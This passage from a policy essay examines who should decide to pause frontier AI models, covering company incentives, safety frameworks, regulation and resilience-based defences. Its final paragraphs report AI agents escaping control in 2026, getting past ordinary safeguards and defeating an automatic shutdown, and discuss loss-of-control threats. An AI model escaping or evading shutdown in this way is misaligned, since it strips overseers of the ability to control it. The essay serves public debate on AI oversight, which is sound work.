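In all these cases, the company that built the model also ran the tests, interpreted the results, decided what to do and bore the cost of stopping. OpenAI's monitoring alone takes about 20% extra computing power, according to The Next Web.

Companies have a reason to pause too rarely, even if they estimate the danger honestly, because they can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving to society is $5 billion, so the pause is worthwhile. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected saving is at most $0.5 billion, a quarter of what the pause costs. The incentive to pause is even weaker if rivals keep going.

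Companies' published commitments only partly correct for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against standards based on those of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and they often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

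Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is more positive about the leading companies and finds firm promises to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But he notes that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. That could be reasonable, since one company's restraint achieves less when the danger already exists elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful developer weaken other developers' standards.

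A company can change its own rules just as they begin to apply. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, around the time it was deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to revise the framework, since much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is changing a rule because it is outdated or to avoid following it.

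Governments already have some authority to act. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is very small compared with the cost of a pause. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer that refuses. This power is less useful when the dangerous model is still in training.

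*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a stronger system. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors don't always get problems fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its problems.

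Mengesha suggests that companies and governments file their plans in a public registry before a crisis, saying what would make them act and what they would do. A company might forfeit money if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first threshold would be. This omission could matter a lot, because Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a shared defence when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was.

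Critics say companies that ask for regulation are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would barely affect Anthropic but could ruin a small competitor. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. According to TensorFeed, SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. But large companies could still influence which tests count as proof of safety. The objection is a good reason to have independent people design the tests, but it doesn't show that developers should decide alone.

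False alarms are a harder problem. If an agency wrongly blocks a model, people lose its benefits, and Mengesha warns that such mistakes damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. Officials might also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster they allowed but might never notice a useful model they delayed. Companies are biased toward too little caution. Lifland expects people to dispute these judgments whoever makes them, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still rather give the government power than trust companies. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to reach a threshold. A cap works without a warning, but it would also slow research that turned out to be harmless.

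### Protection that needs no warning

Capital buffers, building codes and caps on computing power protect people without a forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that nobody can predict AI's risks well enough to base policy on one forecast. They think governments should therefore favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage across many possible futures. An email filter, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, whereas an AI model used to write the message may have no way to distinguish fraud from ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them would matter more.

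The case for resilience is strongest in cybersecurity. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry worm used that flaw 59 days later and infected more than 200,000 computers. Many owners hadn't installed the fix, so more warning would not have helped them. AI can now find such flaws faster, and OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", when defenders may have a temporary advantage. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, defenders with early access have at least twice as long as Windows users had in 2017. Organisations will waste that time if they still take months to install updates.

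Biological defences can also work without a forecast. Better ventilation removes airborne viruses whether they came from an animal or a laboratory, and companies that make DNA can check every order for dangerous sequences. Such measures matter because even if scientists could deliver a new vaccine in 100 days, an epidemic that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold before then. Masks and clean air could slow it before anyone had identified the virus.

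Resilience may not be enough if people lose control of a very capable AI. Strong buildings survive earthquakes partly because the shaking isn't aimed at their weak points, but a hostile AI might search for weaknesses its defenders had overlooked. Resilience also assumes that people can repair the damage and learn from it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were far less developed than their other safeguards and often amounted to descriptions of open research questions.

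Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of superintelligence is speculative, and that people can keep control of AI with ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shutdowns. The events of 2026 partly support this, because people stopped the escaped agents before they caused a catastrophe. But those agents were much weaker than the AI that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and they still got past ordinary safeguards more than once. September's escape came soon after OpenAI strengthened its defences, and the automatic shutdown failed.
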